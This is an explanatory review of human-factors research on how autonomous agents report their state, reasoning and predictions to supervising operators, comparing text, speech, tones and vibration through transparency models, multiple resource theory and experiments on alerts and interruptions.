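# Visual, auditory and combined feedback from autonomous agents to their operators

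## What does an autonomous agent tell its operator, and through which channels?

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or computer program that pursues a goal for some time without step-by-step human direction. Examples include survey drones, self-driving cars and programs that plan routes for other machines. Most still have an operator, a person who supervises the agent, works alongside it or can overrule it. The operator has to know what the agent is doing, and learns much of this from the agent's own reports, such as a line on a map, a sentence on a screen, a spoken warning, a coloured light or a tone. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, run experiments to find out which of these reports help.

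Operators still need reports from better agents, and may need them more, because the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and to step in effectively when something goes wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this problem the automation conundrum.

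An operator at a chemical plant might check inspection video for leaks and corrosion while supervising the three small vehicles that carry the cameras. Suppose one vehicle should be driving east to the pump house, but its marker turns north on the operator's map. The vehicle may have met an obstacle, lost its position or found a quicker route. The marker looks the same in every case, so the operator has to stop watching the video to find out what happened.

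### Reports about the agent and reports about the human

Agent transparency is how well an agent's reports let its operator understand its actions, its reasoning and the results it expects. Engineers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that a remote-controlled robot can be transparent when the operator forgets it is there and feels present at the remote site. They call this "seeing-through". Research on agent transparency concerns what they call "seeing-into", where the design makes the machine's workings visible.

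The most widely used account of what an agent should disclose is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on situation awareness. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. The SAT model sorts the agent's reports into similar levels, and Vehicle 2 could send a message at each one.

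| SAT level | What the agent reports | Message from Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, actions and plans | "Leaving the east road. Heading for the pump house by the north track." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them, including limits and trade-offs | "Water on the east road is too deep to cross. The north track is longer but dry." |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, and how sure it is | "Arrival at 14:20, six minutes late. One chance in five that soft ground forces a return." |

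The operator does not always need all three. Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, that Chen's team allowed for this from the start. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough for a decision. For example, an operator with ten seconds to stop Vehicle 2 can decide without knowing the depth of the water.

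Experimenters have also defined the levels of transparency differently. Bhaskara compared the displays in five sets of experiments and found that the level above "reasoning" could mean predicted outcomes in one, uncertainty in another and more reasoning in a third. In one simulated convoy task, the basic message recommended a change of path. The next version gave dense fog as the reason, and the fullest version added that the fog report was an hour old, but predicted no outcome. Two experiments that report an effect of "high transparency" may therefore have tested quite different messages.

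The SAT model deals mainly with the agent's information about itself and its task. A year earlier, the psychologist Joseph Lyons had proposed a broader scheme with two categories. One of them, robot-to-human transparency, covers what the agent reports about itself, its task and its surroundings. According to Bhaskara, Lyons divided this category into the agent's purpose, its present task and progress, how it analyses information, and its model of the environment. All three of Vehicle 2's messages fall under robot-to-human transparency.

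Robot-of-human transparency covers what the agent reports about its understanding of the human. Part of this concerns teamwork, including who is responsible for which task and how much the agent may decide alone. Vehicle 2 might report, "Detours: vehicle decides. Pump-house video: operator checks. Two clips waiting." The rest concerns the operator's mental, emotional and physical state. If the operator responds slowly to several alerts in a row, the system could report signs of fatigue and offer to take over more of the routing.

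In Lyons's scheme, the second label means that the agent tells the operator what it has inferred about them, so that the operator can see if it is wrong. The label is easy to misread, and Van de Merwe and colleagues describe it as information that passes from the human to the automation. A system does need that information before it can report on the operator, but a camera that silently tracks the operator's eyes doesn't make anything transparent to them.

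### Channel and format

A channel is the sense (sight, hearing or touch) through which the operator receives a message. A format is the form the message takes within that channel. Visual formats include text, graphics and lights. Auditory formats include speech, earcons (short abstract tones or tunes that stand for an event) and sonification (continuous or patterned non-speech sound that tracks changing data). Tactile messages usually use vibration.

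Channel and format are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes experiments hard to interpret. Suppose one group of operators reads Vehicle 2's reason as a printed sentence. If a second group hears the same sentence, the channel changes but the words do not. If the second group instead sees a flooded stretch of road shaded blue on the map, the format changes but the channel is still visual. An experimenter who compares the blue shading with the spoken sentence has changed both, and cannot tell which change produced the result. Even comparing the printed and spoken sentences introduces another difference, because the printed one stays on the screen while the spoken one is gone as soon as it ends.

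An agent can also use two channels together. In redundant presentation, both carry the same content, as when the screen shows "Water on the east road is too deep to cross" while a voice reads it aloud. In complementary presentation, each carries different content, as when a map shows the new route while a voice gives the reason for it. A caption printed beside the route is neither, because both parts use sight. Redundant presentation gives the operator a second chance to catch the message. Complementary presentation conveys more, but an operator who misses either part loses information. Theories of attention suggest that splitting information between eyes and ears will sometimes help.

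### How researchers measure the effect on the operator

Researchers try to measure operators' understanding directly, because an operator may like a display and learn nothing from it. The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with right answers, such as where Vehicle 2 is, why it left the road and when it will arrive. The score is the share of correct answers.

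A simpler method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe one experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores but left SART scores unchanged, and they suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. That difference is serious for an operator who mistakenly feels well informed about Vehicle 2.

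Situation awareness is also worth measuring because it tends to accompany good task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an *Ergonomics* meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. Because the association is only moderate, operators may understand the situation and still act too late, so a gain in understanding can't be treated as a gain in performance.

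Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some researchers add a second task and check whether performance on it drops, or record eye movements and other bodily signs. NASA-TLX scores can rise for unexpected reasons. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people supervised a robot on a course, and fuller explanations raised the workload score mainly by raising the physical demand rating, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

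In 2015, Boyce and colleagues reported an experiment in which 45 US college students monitored a simulated ground vehicle, an icon that moved along a predefined path, and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. Another also saw the terrain features that helped or hindered it, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The designers expected awareness to rise with each addition, but neither the answers nor the workload ratings differed significantly between the groups. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose over the session only in the group with the middle amount of information. Higher trust is not necessarily better, because designers want calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is, and a rise in a questionnaire score cannot show that.

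### Does transparency help at all?

One null result from an experiment with students and a moving icon is limited evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed experiment from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared levels of transparency in safety-critical work and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks. The effect of transparency depended on what the operator had to do.

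In six of the experiments, an agent proposed a plan and the operator accepted or rejected it. Transparency mostly helped people to use good proposals and turn down bad ones. Some operators decided faster and others more slowly, and none of these experiments found a change in workload. In five experiments, the operator supervised the agent and could intervene, as the operator of the inspection vehicles can. With transparency, awareness and performance tended to improve, and workload more often fell than rose. In the last six, people only watched, and the results were unclear, largely because watching produces little performance to measure.

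Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload, even though some of the displays contained a lot of extra material. This counts against the most obvious objection to transparency, that it will overload operators, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the task, mostly students and members of the public. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small experiment can easily miss a real increase in workload. Several papers reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results and had to compare them in words.

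The most realistic evidence in the set complicates the favourable trend. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the two experiments on automation of individual components, the interface showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, gave operators dedicated displays for detailed monitoring and added verbal messages about what the automation was doing. Operators responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations and reported less workload.

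In the third experiment, a simulated agent ran a start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its past and present activities. The displays gave no clear benefit, and the operators became worse at detecting deviations and verifying information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that watching the plant and the agent at the same time was more than the operators could manage, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The experiments changed the kind of automation along with the displays, so the cause remains uncertain. A comparable display for the inspection vehicles would be a new window showing Vehicle 2's reasoning beside the video that the operator is supposed to be checking.

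Later reviews have covered more experiments and have not reached a simple conclusion. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on 81 studies, according to Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), a talk on her doctoral research at the University of Toronto. Researchers cite the meta-analysis for the view that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing decisions or adding perceived workload.

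Rajabiyazdi is more sceptical. She compared interfaces that disclosed one additional type of information about the automation with interfaces that withheld it, and could fairly combine ten of the 46 eligible experiments she found. She concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that one cannot say from those ten whether transparency improves task performance on average. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with advice from a working machine-learning model. She found no evidence that showing them the model's rationale improved their decisions about when to rely on it, their trust, their performance or their workload.

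Failing to establish an average benefit does not show that there is none, especially with ten studies whose effects may truly differ. Rajabiyazdi lists further limits: incomplete reporting in the original papers, no check yet for publication bias or study quality, and no pooled analysis yet of trust, workload or awareness. Her conclusion that there is "little evidence" for transparency as a generalizable principle is still compatible with most of what van de Merwe and colleagues found. An explanation that helps an operator reject a bad plan may not help someone who only watches, and the average benefit across both would then be small. The safest reading is that transparency helps in some tasks and designs, but that a designer cannot count on it in a new system without testing it.

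These reviews barely address the choice of channel. The experiments in the 2022 review varied the amount of information, and the designs it describes in detail consist largely of icons, colours, text and extra screens. In 2016 Shan Lakhmani, one of Boyce's co-authors, and three colleagues proposed research on how the remaining choices combine. They asked how telling people whether they are doing their share of the work would affect their performance and their relationship with the agent, and whether different visual and auditory signals could make this feedback more precise. They also asked whether a human-like avatar with a natural voice would bring the same benefits as flashing lights and beeps. Lakhmani later ran an experiment on another of their questions, whether reports about the division of labour would work as well alone as reports about the agent and its task, or whether operators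 would do better with both.

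## Why would the choice of channel matter?

When Vehicle 2 turns north, the operator at the chemical plant is watching inspection video. Hearing the reason for the detour, rather than reading it, would let them keep their eyes on the video. This is the usual argument for giving busy people information by sound, and psychologists have developed it into a theory that predicts how badly two tasks will interfere. Other research on attention, memory and learning suggests that sound also has drawbacks.

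### Multiple resource theory

Early theories of attention gave designers little reason to care which channel they used. According to single-channel theory, people work on one task at a time and switch between tasks. In 1973, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that people can do tasks at the same time, but that the tasks share one general pool of mental effort. He acknowledged that some interference between tasks did not fit this theory.

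Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist at the University of Illinois, compared more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) describes the resulting theory that people have several separate resources, each limited, and that two tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. The resources differ along four dimensions.

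| Dimension | Separate resources | Example at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking; choosing and carrying out an action | Looking for a leak; clicking to mark it |
| Code | Spatial; verbal | Judging where a pipe runs; understanding a sentence |
| Modality | Visual; auditory | Watching the video; listening to Vehicle 2 |
| Visual channel | Focal, for detail and reading; ambient, for movement and orientation | Reading a gauge; sensing that the camera is moving |

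Sight and hearing count as separate resources only while the operator is taking in a message. Working out what the message means, such as how a flooded road affects the schedule, takes the same verbal thinking whether the operator read it or heard it. A spoken message should therefore still interfere with watching video, but less than a printed one.

Wickens chose dimensions that match both known divisions in the brain and decisions designers make, such as whether to use text or speech. Other researchers divide attention differently, and one scheme has 17 resources. Touch has no settled place in the theory. Bovard, Sprehn and colleagues interrupted 31 people during a driving video and found that response times fitted the theory for sights and sounds but not for vibrations (*Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task Performance*, 2018).

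### A worked calculation

Wickens published a computational version of the theory in *Multiple resources and performance prediction* (2002). Horrey and Wickens applied it to driving in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control* (2003). Their method adds the total demand of two tasks to a measure of how much the tasks compete.

The analyst first scores each task's use of each resource, with 0 for none, 1 for some and higher numbers for heavier use. For illustration, suppose that watching the inspection video scores 2 for focal vision and 1 for spatial thinking, a total of 3. A short route message scores 1 for verbal thinking, plus 1 for focal vision if it is text or 1 for auditory-verbal perception if it is speech. The total demand is 3 + 2 = 5 in either case.

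The difference comes from the conflict term. Horrey and Wickens provide a matrix with a value for every pair of resources. A value of 0 would mean that two tasks can use the pair at once without interference, and 1 means that they cannot do so at all, as when both tasks require a spoken answer. The analyst adds the values for every pairing of a resource that the message uses with one that the video uses.

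| Resource the message uses | Conflict with focal vision | Conflict with spatial thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Focal vision (text only) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Auditory-verbal perception (speech only) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Verbal thinking (text and speech) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For text, the conflict is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.6. For speech, it is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0. Adding the demand of 5 gives 7.6 for text and 7.0 for speech, so the model predicts less interference from speech.

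This result assumes that speech is as easy to take in as text. But when Horrey and Wickens had drivers read back telephone numbers in their own study, they scored the demand at 6 for numbers that were heard, 3 for digits near the line of sight and 4 for digits on a lower display. If a longer spoken message from Vehicle 2 scores 2 for listening and 2 for verbal thinking, its demand doubles. Text on a separate screen might score 2 for focal vision instead of 1.

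Horrey and Wickens also rescale demand and conflict before adding them, so that each runs from 0 for the easiest combination in the set to 1 for the hardest. The table shows this step for four versions of the message.

| Version of the message | Total demand | Conflict | Interference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short speech | 5 | 2.0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Text beside the video | 5 | 2.6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
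| Long speech | 7 | 2.0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Text on a separate screen | 6 | 2.6 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

The zero means only that short speech interferes least of the four options. Long speech and nearby text tie because the rescaling gives a difference of 0.6 in conflict the same weight as a difference of 2 in demand. Without rescaling, nearby text would score 7.6, between short speech at 7.0 and long speech at 9.0, with lower scores meaning less interference. Whether speech or text ranks better can therefore depend on how hard the analyst thinks listening is.

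Wickens also describes a simpler version for quick comparisons. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the analyst adds one point for every dimension on which the tasks use the same resource. If the video task is difficult and the message is easy, text scores 3 for demand and 3 for overlap (stage, modality and visual channel), for a total of 6 out of 8. Speech overlaps only on stage, so its total is 4.

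### What the model predicts well, and what it leaves out

Horrey and Wickens tested their predictions with 25 people in a driving simulator. The study measured performance and did not involve an autonomous agent. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the telephone task slowed responses to road hazards, although that figure rests on only three data points. It accounted for 85% of the variation in response times to the numbers (Wickens later gave this figure as 92%) and 2% of the variation in lane keeping.

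The drivers seem to have prioritized steering at the expense of the other tasks. The model can't predict this, because it estimates only the total interference between two tasks, not which of them will get worse. For the plant operator, the same score could mean a missed leak or a missed detour. The scores also only rank the designs, so they can't show whether any of them is safe enough.

It also applies mainly to people who are overloaded. Wickens argues that an operator with attention to spare can absorb the extra demand, so the overlap between tasks matters much less. Some interference is unrelated to resources. People confuse similar material, for example, so an operator reading pipe numbers off the video may mix them up with numbers in a route message, even a spoken one.

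Recent work supports the conflict term but adds to it. In *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), 39 people followed a moving target and did a digit task in virtual reality. A model with both conflict and demand fitted the results better than one with demand alone, and adding a penalty for the visual distance between the tasks improved the fit further. In *Multitasking Tug-of-War* (El Iskandarani, Bolton and Riggs, 2025), people tracked a target while detecting signals by eye or ear. Speeding up the signals increased the loss in performance from combining the tasks in either channel. Making the signals harder to tell apart increased it only when they were visual.

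The experiment closest to the plant operator's job is Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*. Twenty-four pilots flew one or two simulated drones, searched camera images for targets and watched for system failures. They performed better when some of the information came by sound. Sound worked especially well for reporting system failures, which pilots could then handle largely in parallel with their other work. No single theory explained all the results, and some fitted the old idea that people do one thing at a time.

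Their report also cites an early review by Wickens, in which 13 of 18 studies favoured splitting two tasks between eyes and ears. The advantage was clearest when the visual displays were far apart, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from separate mental resources and how much from not having to move one's eyes.

### Auditory preemption

Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt tried to separate the two explanations in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (2005). They also tested a rival prediction, auditory preemption, that a sound pulls attention away from a visual task more strongly than a visual message would. Multiple resource theory predicts that speaking a message instead of printing it will help both tasks. Preemption predicts that it will help people respond to the message but harm what they were already doing.

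Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a task that stood in for steering a vehicle. About every ten seconds they saw or heard a telephone number and had to say it aloud. The experimenters measured performance on both tasks. The study did not involve an autonomous agent.

When the digits appeared next to the tracking display, preemption explained the results better. Students began responding to spoken digits after 0.62 seconds and to printed ones after 0.90 seconds, but their tracking error while answering was 10% larger with spoken digits. The pattern was the same when the digits were printed directly over the tracking display, so eye movements could not explain the slower responses to print.

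When the digits were 15 degrees away or more, speech was better for both tasks, as multiple resource theory predicts. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 15 degrees is about 16 centimetres, less than the width of most monitors. Performance fell fastest with distance once people had to turn their heads.

Wickens and his co-authors distinguish two ways in which speech could preempt a task. In onset preemption, the start of the sound grabs attention. In strategic preemption, listeners choose to stay with the message because they will lose it if their attention shifts. Strategic preemption should do more harm as messages get longer, but in this experiment the harm did not grow with length, which suggests that onset preemption was the cause. The longest message was only ten digits, however, so the result is weak evidence about a spoken explanation of a route.

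Other evidence suggests that preemption is less general. Nees and Sampsell (2021), in *Simple Auditory and Visual Interruptions of a Continuous Visual Tracking Task*, gave 62 people simple tones or icons while they tracked a target. The icons were more disruptive than the tones, and there was no sign of preemption. A tone takes less effort to process than a string of digits, so the harm in the 2005 experiment may have come partly from what people had to do with the sound.

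Sounds do not always capture attention, either. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines aircraft in the Everglades. The pilots were so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that they did not notice an audible warning.

### Visual dominance

A well-known laboratory finding seems to contradict preemption. In a typical experiment, people press one button for a light, another for a tone, and both buttons when the two come together. They rarely miss either signal alone, but when both arrive at once, they sometimes respond only to the light. Psychologists call this visual dominance, or the Colavita effect, after Francis Colavita, who reported it in 1974. *Vision dominates audition in adults but not children* (2018), a meta-analysis by Hirst, Cragg and Allen, describes one proposed cause, which is that sight and hearing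 help and inhibit each other unequally.

Preemption can occur when a sound arrives while someone is busy with a visual task, and visual dominance can occur when a sight and a sound arrive together and both need a response. An operator could show both effects in the same minute. A voice from Vehicle 2 might draw their attention from the video, and shortly afterwards they might respond to a flashing route on the map without noticing the tone that came with it.

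Visual dominance matters most in complementary presentation, where each channel carries different information. If a flash means "route changed" and a tone means "approval needed", the operator may miss the tone and not know that Vehicle 2 is waiting for approval. Laboratory studies of the effect used very simple signals and quick responses, so they are weaker evidence about messages in full sentences.

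### Speech disappears

Speech does not last, which psychologists call transience, so the listener has to remember it. An operator can leave a printed message and reread it later. *Executive Control* gives the example of dialling a long telephone number. Someone reading the number can stop at any point, but someone who has just heard it is reluctant to stop halfway because they may forget the rest. The chapter therefore concludes that people manage complex information better alongside other tasks when they can see it.

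Speech is also usually slower than reading. Marc Brysbaert's review of reading studies, *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute and read aloud at about 183. At those rates, a 60-word explanation of Vehicle 2's detour takes about 15 seconds to read and 20 seconds to hear. A synthetic voice can speak faster than a person reading aloud, but somewhat less clearly.

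The five-second difference matters less than what the operator can do while taking in the message. They can keep their eyes on the video during 20 seconds of speech, though not their full attention, whereas 15 seconds of reading takes their eyes off it unless they look up between lines, which text makes easy. Text is also easier to search, so an operator who only wants the new arrival time can find "14:20" in a printed paragraph at a glance, while a listener has to wait until the voice reaches it.

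A replay button would solve part of the problem, but the operator would have to notice they had missed something and then listen for another 20 seconds. Transience is hardly a problem for a short warning such as "Vehicle 2 has stopped", because the operator has little to remember.

### What research on learning adds

Educational psychologists have run many experiments on spoken and printed explanations. Typically, students study a diagram or animation with an explanation and then take a test. Three of the effects they have found bear on how an agent should explain itself.

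The modality effect is the finding that students learn more from a picture when its explanation is spoken rather than printed. The usual explanation, which resembles multiple resource theory, is that print competes with the picture for the student's eyes. In *Meta-analysis of the Modality Effect* (2005), Paul Ginns combined 43 comparisons and found an average advantage for speech of 0.72 standard deviations. An advantage that size puts the average listener above about three quarters of the readers.

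The effect depends on the pace of the lesson and the length of the passages. Ginns found a large advantage when the lesson ran at a fixed pace, but none when students controlled the pace themselves, presumably because they had time to look at both text and picture. Wayne Leahy and John Sweller found in *Cognitive Load Theory, Modality of Presentation and the Transient Information Effect* (2011) that speech helped children when the passages were short, but print was better when they were long.

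Students learn less when they have to combine two sources that make sense only together, such as a diagram and a key on another page, than when the labels are on the diagram itself. This is called the split-attention effect. Ginns analysed 50 comparisons in *Integrating Information* (2006) and found an average advantage of 0.85 standard deviations for putting related material close together in space or time. The advantage was greater for complex material. For the plant operator, this favours writing "too deep to cross" on the flooded stretch of the map over listing the reason in a separate window.

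The redundancy effect is that students can learn less when a lesson repeats the same information in another form. Someone looking at a diagram while listening to an explanation may waste effort checking the voice against identical words on the screen. But the evidence on repeating words is mixed. Olusola Adesope and John Nesbit reviewed 57 studies in *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2012). Students who both heard and read the words did better than students who only heard them, but no better than students who only read them. The benefit of adding print depended on the students' prior knowledge, the pacing and whether the lesson included pictures.

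These results may not carry over to supervision. Speech may help a student, who has one task, connect an explanation to the diagram it describes. The plant operator has at least two tasks and needs to keep Vehicle 2's message separate from the video of the pipes, because the two are unrelated.

The goals differ as well. Teachers want students to remember a lesson and apply it later. An operator may need to understand a detour for only a minute, but has to do so before the vehicle reaches soft ground, and without missing a leak. Most students in these experiments were also new to the material. An experienced operator may need a much shorter explanation than a novice, and the choice between speech and print matters most for long explanations.

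### Where the predictions conflict

Both theories predict that speech will work better than text on a distant screen for a short message, because it saves the operator from looking away and uses a less crowded channel. If the text is beside the video, multiple resource theory still predicts that speech will help the operator follow both the vehicle and the video, but preemption predicts that speech will make the operator respond faster to the vehicle and miss more leaks. An experiment that measured only the response to the vehicle would favour speech under either theory, so the experimenter has to measure performance on both tasks.

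Long explanations produce a different disagreement. The conflict term favours speech at any length, while transience favours text once there is more than the operator can easily remember. Before rescaling, an analyst can make the computational model favour text too by giving long speech a higher demand score. But the model does not supply that score, and choosing it after seeing the results explains them without predicting anything. The next sections look at experiments on interruptions and explanations, which can show when one effect outweighs the other.

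Because speech is transient, redundant presentation should help operators by letting them read whatever they failed to hear. Research on the redundancy effect predicts that it will hinder them if they try to read and listen at the same time. The same displayed text could therefore help an operator who comes back to it later and distract one who reads along. With complementary presentation, visual dominance predicts that operators are more likely to miss the spoken part when both parts begin together.

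Multiple resource theory also predicts that the channel will make little difference when the operator's main task is easy. If the video shows an empty road and the other two vehicles are parked, the operator has attention to spare and can read or listen without much harm to other tasks. An experiment with an easy main task could therefore find no difference between text and speech, even if the choice would matter a great deal on a busy shift.

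## Which channel gets an operator's attention, and at what cost?

Suppose Vehicle 2 stops at the flooded road and cannot take the north track until the plant operator approves it. The operator has to notice that the vehicle is waiting before they can weigh any explanation. An alert is meant to get their attention, and experimenters score it by how often and how quickly people respond. It also takes attention away from the work the operator was already doing, which here is looking for leaks in the inspection video. Researchers call that work the ongoing task, and they call the alert and the response it requires the interrupting task.

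When people's eyes are busy, they usually notice a sound or a vibration sooner than a new mark on a screen. It is much less certain that sounds and vibrations also disrupt the ongoing task less.

### Results from pooled experiments

*Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet et al., 2011) combined 29 studies of people who controlled a simulated vehicle while other tasks interrupted them. People did better on the interrupting task when it was auditory, but their control of the vehicle generally did not improve. These results only partly support multiple resource theory, which predicts that both would improve.

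In the same review, presenting the same information by sight and sound helped people notice alerts, find locations and get verbal messages right, but it slowed their responses to verbal messages. It is therefore reasonable to sound a tone when Vehicle 2's marker flashes, but the result doesn't justify reading every printed message aloud.

*Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013), a larger review by Sara Lu and the same five researchers, covered 68 studies and added touch to the comparison. People responded faster to touch than to sound when the message was not urgent. They responded more accurately to touch when the signal was simple and to sound when it was complex. The two reviews probably share many experiments, so neither independently confirms the other.

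In *Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance*, Burke, Prewett and colleagues (2006) found that, across 43 studies, adding sound or touch to visual feedback shortened reaction times and raised performance scores but did not reduce errors. Sound helped most when people had a single task (an average gain of 0.87 standard deviations) and a normal workload (0.71), while touch helped most with several tasks (0.77) and a high workload (0.84).

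Touch helped most in situations like that of the plant operator, who has video to check and three vehicles to supervise. The gain from adding touch was smaller across all conditions, averaging 0.38 standard deviations in a companion analysis. The studies also covered many kinds of feedback besides alerts, such as help with aiming at a target.

A later set of five meta-analyses, *When to use vibrotactile displays?* (2022), found touch better than sight for alerts and for people already doing a visual task, but found little evidence of a difference between touch and sound. So for operators whose eyes are already occupied, using a channel other than the screen matters more than whether that channel is touch or sound.

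### Interrupting an air traffic controller

Averages don't show what people do when they are interrupted. In *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management by Indicating the Modality and Urgency*, Ho, Nikolic and colleagues (2004) gave a simulated air traffic control job to 48 Ohio State University students with no experience of such work. For an hour, the students kept aircraft apart, changed their altitudes, handed them over to neighbouring sectors and reported any that strayed off course. They had about eight aircraft at quiet times and 16 at busy ones. The experiment measured performance and did not involve an autonomous agent.

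Each student received 24 interruptions. A red box flashed on the screen, and students pressed the space bar when they noticed it. They then had to count the fast pulses in a series of 12 to 15 fast and slow pulses. The pulses were flashing circles on the screen, beeps in a headset or vibrations on the wrists. Urgent counting tasks started at once, but students could delay the others for up to two minutes.

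The experiment shows what happens after an alert, when the task it announces competes with work already under way. It does not show which type of alert people notice best, because the alert, a red box, was always visual.

Two earlier reports by Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, *Supporting Timesharing and Interruption Management Through Multimodal Information Presentation* (2001) and *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management*, give further results for what appear to be 32 of the same students. The table combines the figures for these students.

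| Measure | Visual pulses | Beeps | Vibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before starting a non-urgent count | 22.4 s | about 15 s | about 15 s |
| Share of counts done while also controlling traffic | 16.0% | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| Correct non-urgent counts when also controlling traffic | 27% | 78% | 57% |

(The reports give 14.7 and 15.7 seconds for the two shorter waits, but disagree about which belongs to sound and which to touch. The difference between them was not significant.)

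When students did the counting on its own, the channel made no difference. They seem to have understood that two visual tasks would clash, because they put off the visual counts by an average of 37.7 seconds at the busiest times. Thirty-one of the 32 said the visual version was the hardest.

The 27% figure is uncertain because it rests on few cases. Each student had eight visual counts, or 256 in all, and 16% of those is only 41 cases, some of which were urgent and so aren't included in the 27%. The 2004 paper found that students counted vibrations less well when they controlled traffic at the same time, but one of the earlier reports found no significant loss. In all the reports, visual counting suffered and counting sounds was affected least.

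The 2004 paper mainly compared three groups of 16 students. One group saw only that a task was waiting, another could click to see its channel, priority and time left, and the third saw these details automatically. All three groups counted correctly about nine times in ten. In the traffic control, however, the group that saw the details automatically had 15 late or missed handovers in total, compared with 22 in the group that had to click and 38 in the group that had no details.

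The wording of an alert can therefore protect the ongoing task, whichever channel the alert uses. "Vehicle 2 needs approval, two minutes left" tells the plant operator that there is time to finish checking a pipe joint, which a bare flashing light does not. The students still had to look away from the traffic to read those details. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, put the details into the cue itself. The position, pulse rate and length of a light or vibration indicated the type of task waiting, its importance and how long it would take. Thirty people doing a continuous visual task could detect and interpret these cues reliably.

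The channel an operator's current task uses also matters. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes research by Kara Latorella at NASA in which pilots took longer to acknowledge an interruption when they were listening to something than when they were looking at something. They could not pause what they were hearing. If the plant operator is on the radio when Vehicle 2 stops, a tone may have to compete with a colleague's voice.

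### Drones and robotic vehicles

In 2005, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang reported an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones. The pilots had to follow the mission route, search for targets and watch for system failures. Some had to spot failures by watching the gauges, while others heard an automatic alert. The alerts improved how well pilots handled failures and followed the route.

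The sound alerts did not improve the search for targets, although an autopilot did. This is a problem for the plant, because searching images for targets is the part of the pilots' job most like searching video for leaks. The experiment also compared sound alerts only with no alerts. Some of the benefit must come from having a machine watch the gauges, and a flashing light might have provided much of the same benefit.

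*Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013) tested sound and touch more directly. Sixty cadets at the US Military Academy watched three screens at once. One showed text messages, one the view from a moving vehicle and one a map of friendly and hostile forces. Each five-minute session had 15 targets, and the cadets clicked whenever one appeared. The cue was a tone from under the screen with the target, a vibration on that side of a belt, or both. The displays were simulated and the cues scripted. The experiment measured performance, workload and preference.

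| Cue | Response time | Targets missed | False responses | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 s | 2.33 | 3.00 | 35.6 |
| Vibration | 1.94 s | 1.67 | 1.56 | 24.6 |
| Tone | 2.12 s | 0.55 | 0.78 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.93 s | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21.3 |

Every cue made the cadets faster and lowered their workload. Only the tone and the combined cue significantly reduced misses and false responses, and the combined cue did not do significantly better than the tone alone. Still, the cadets preferred the combined cue.

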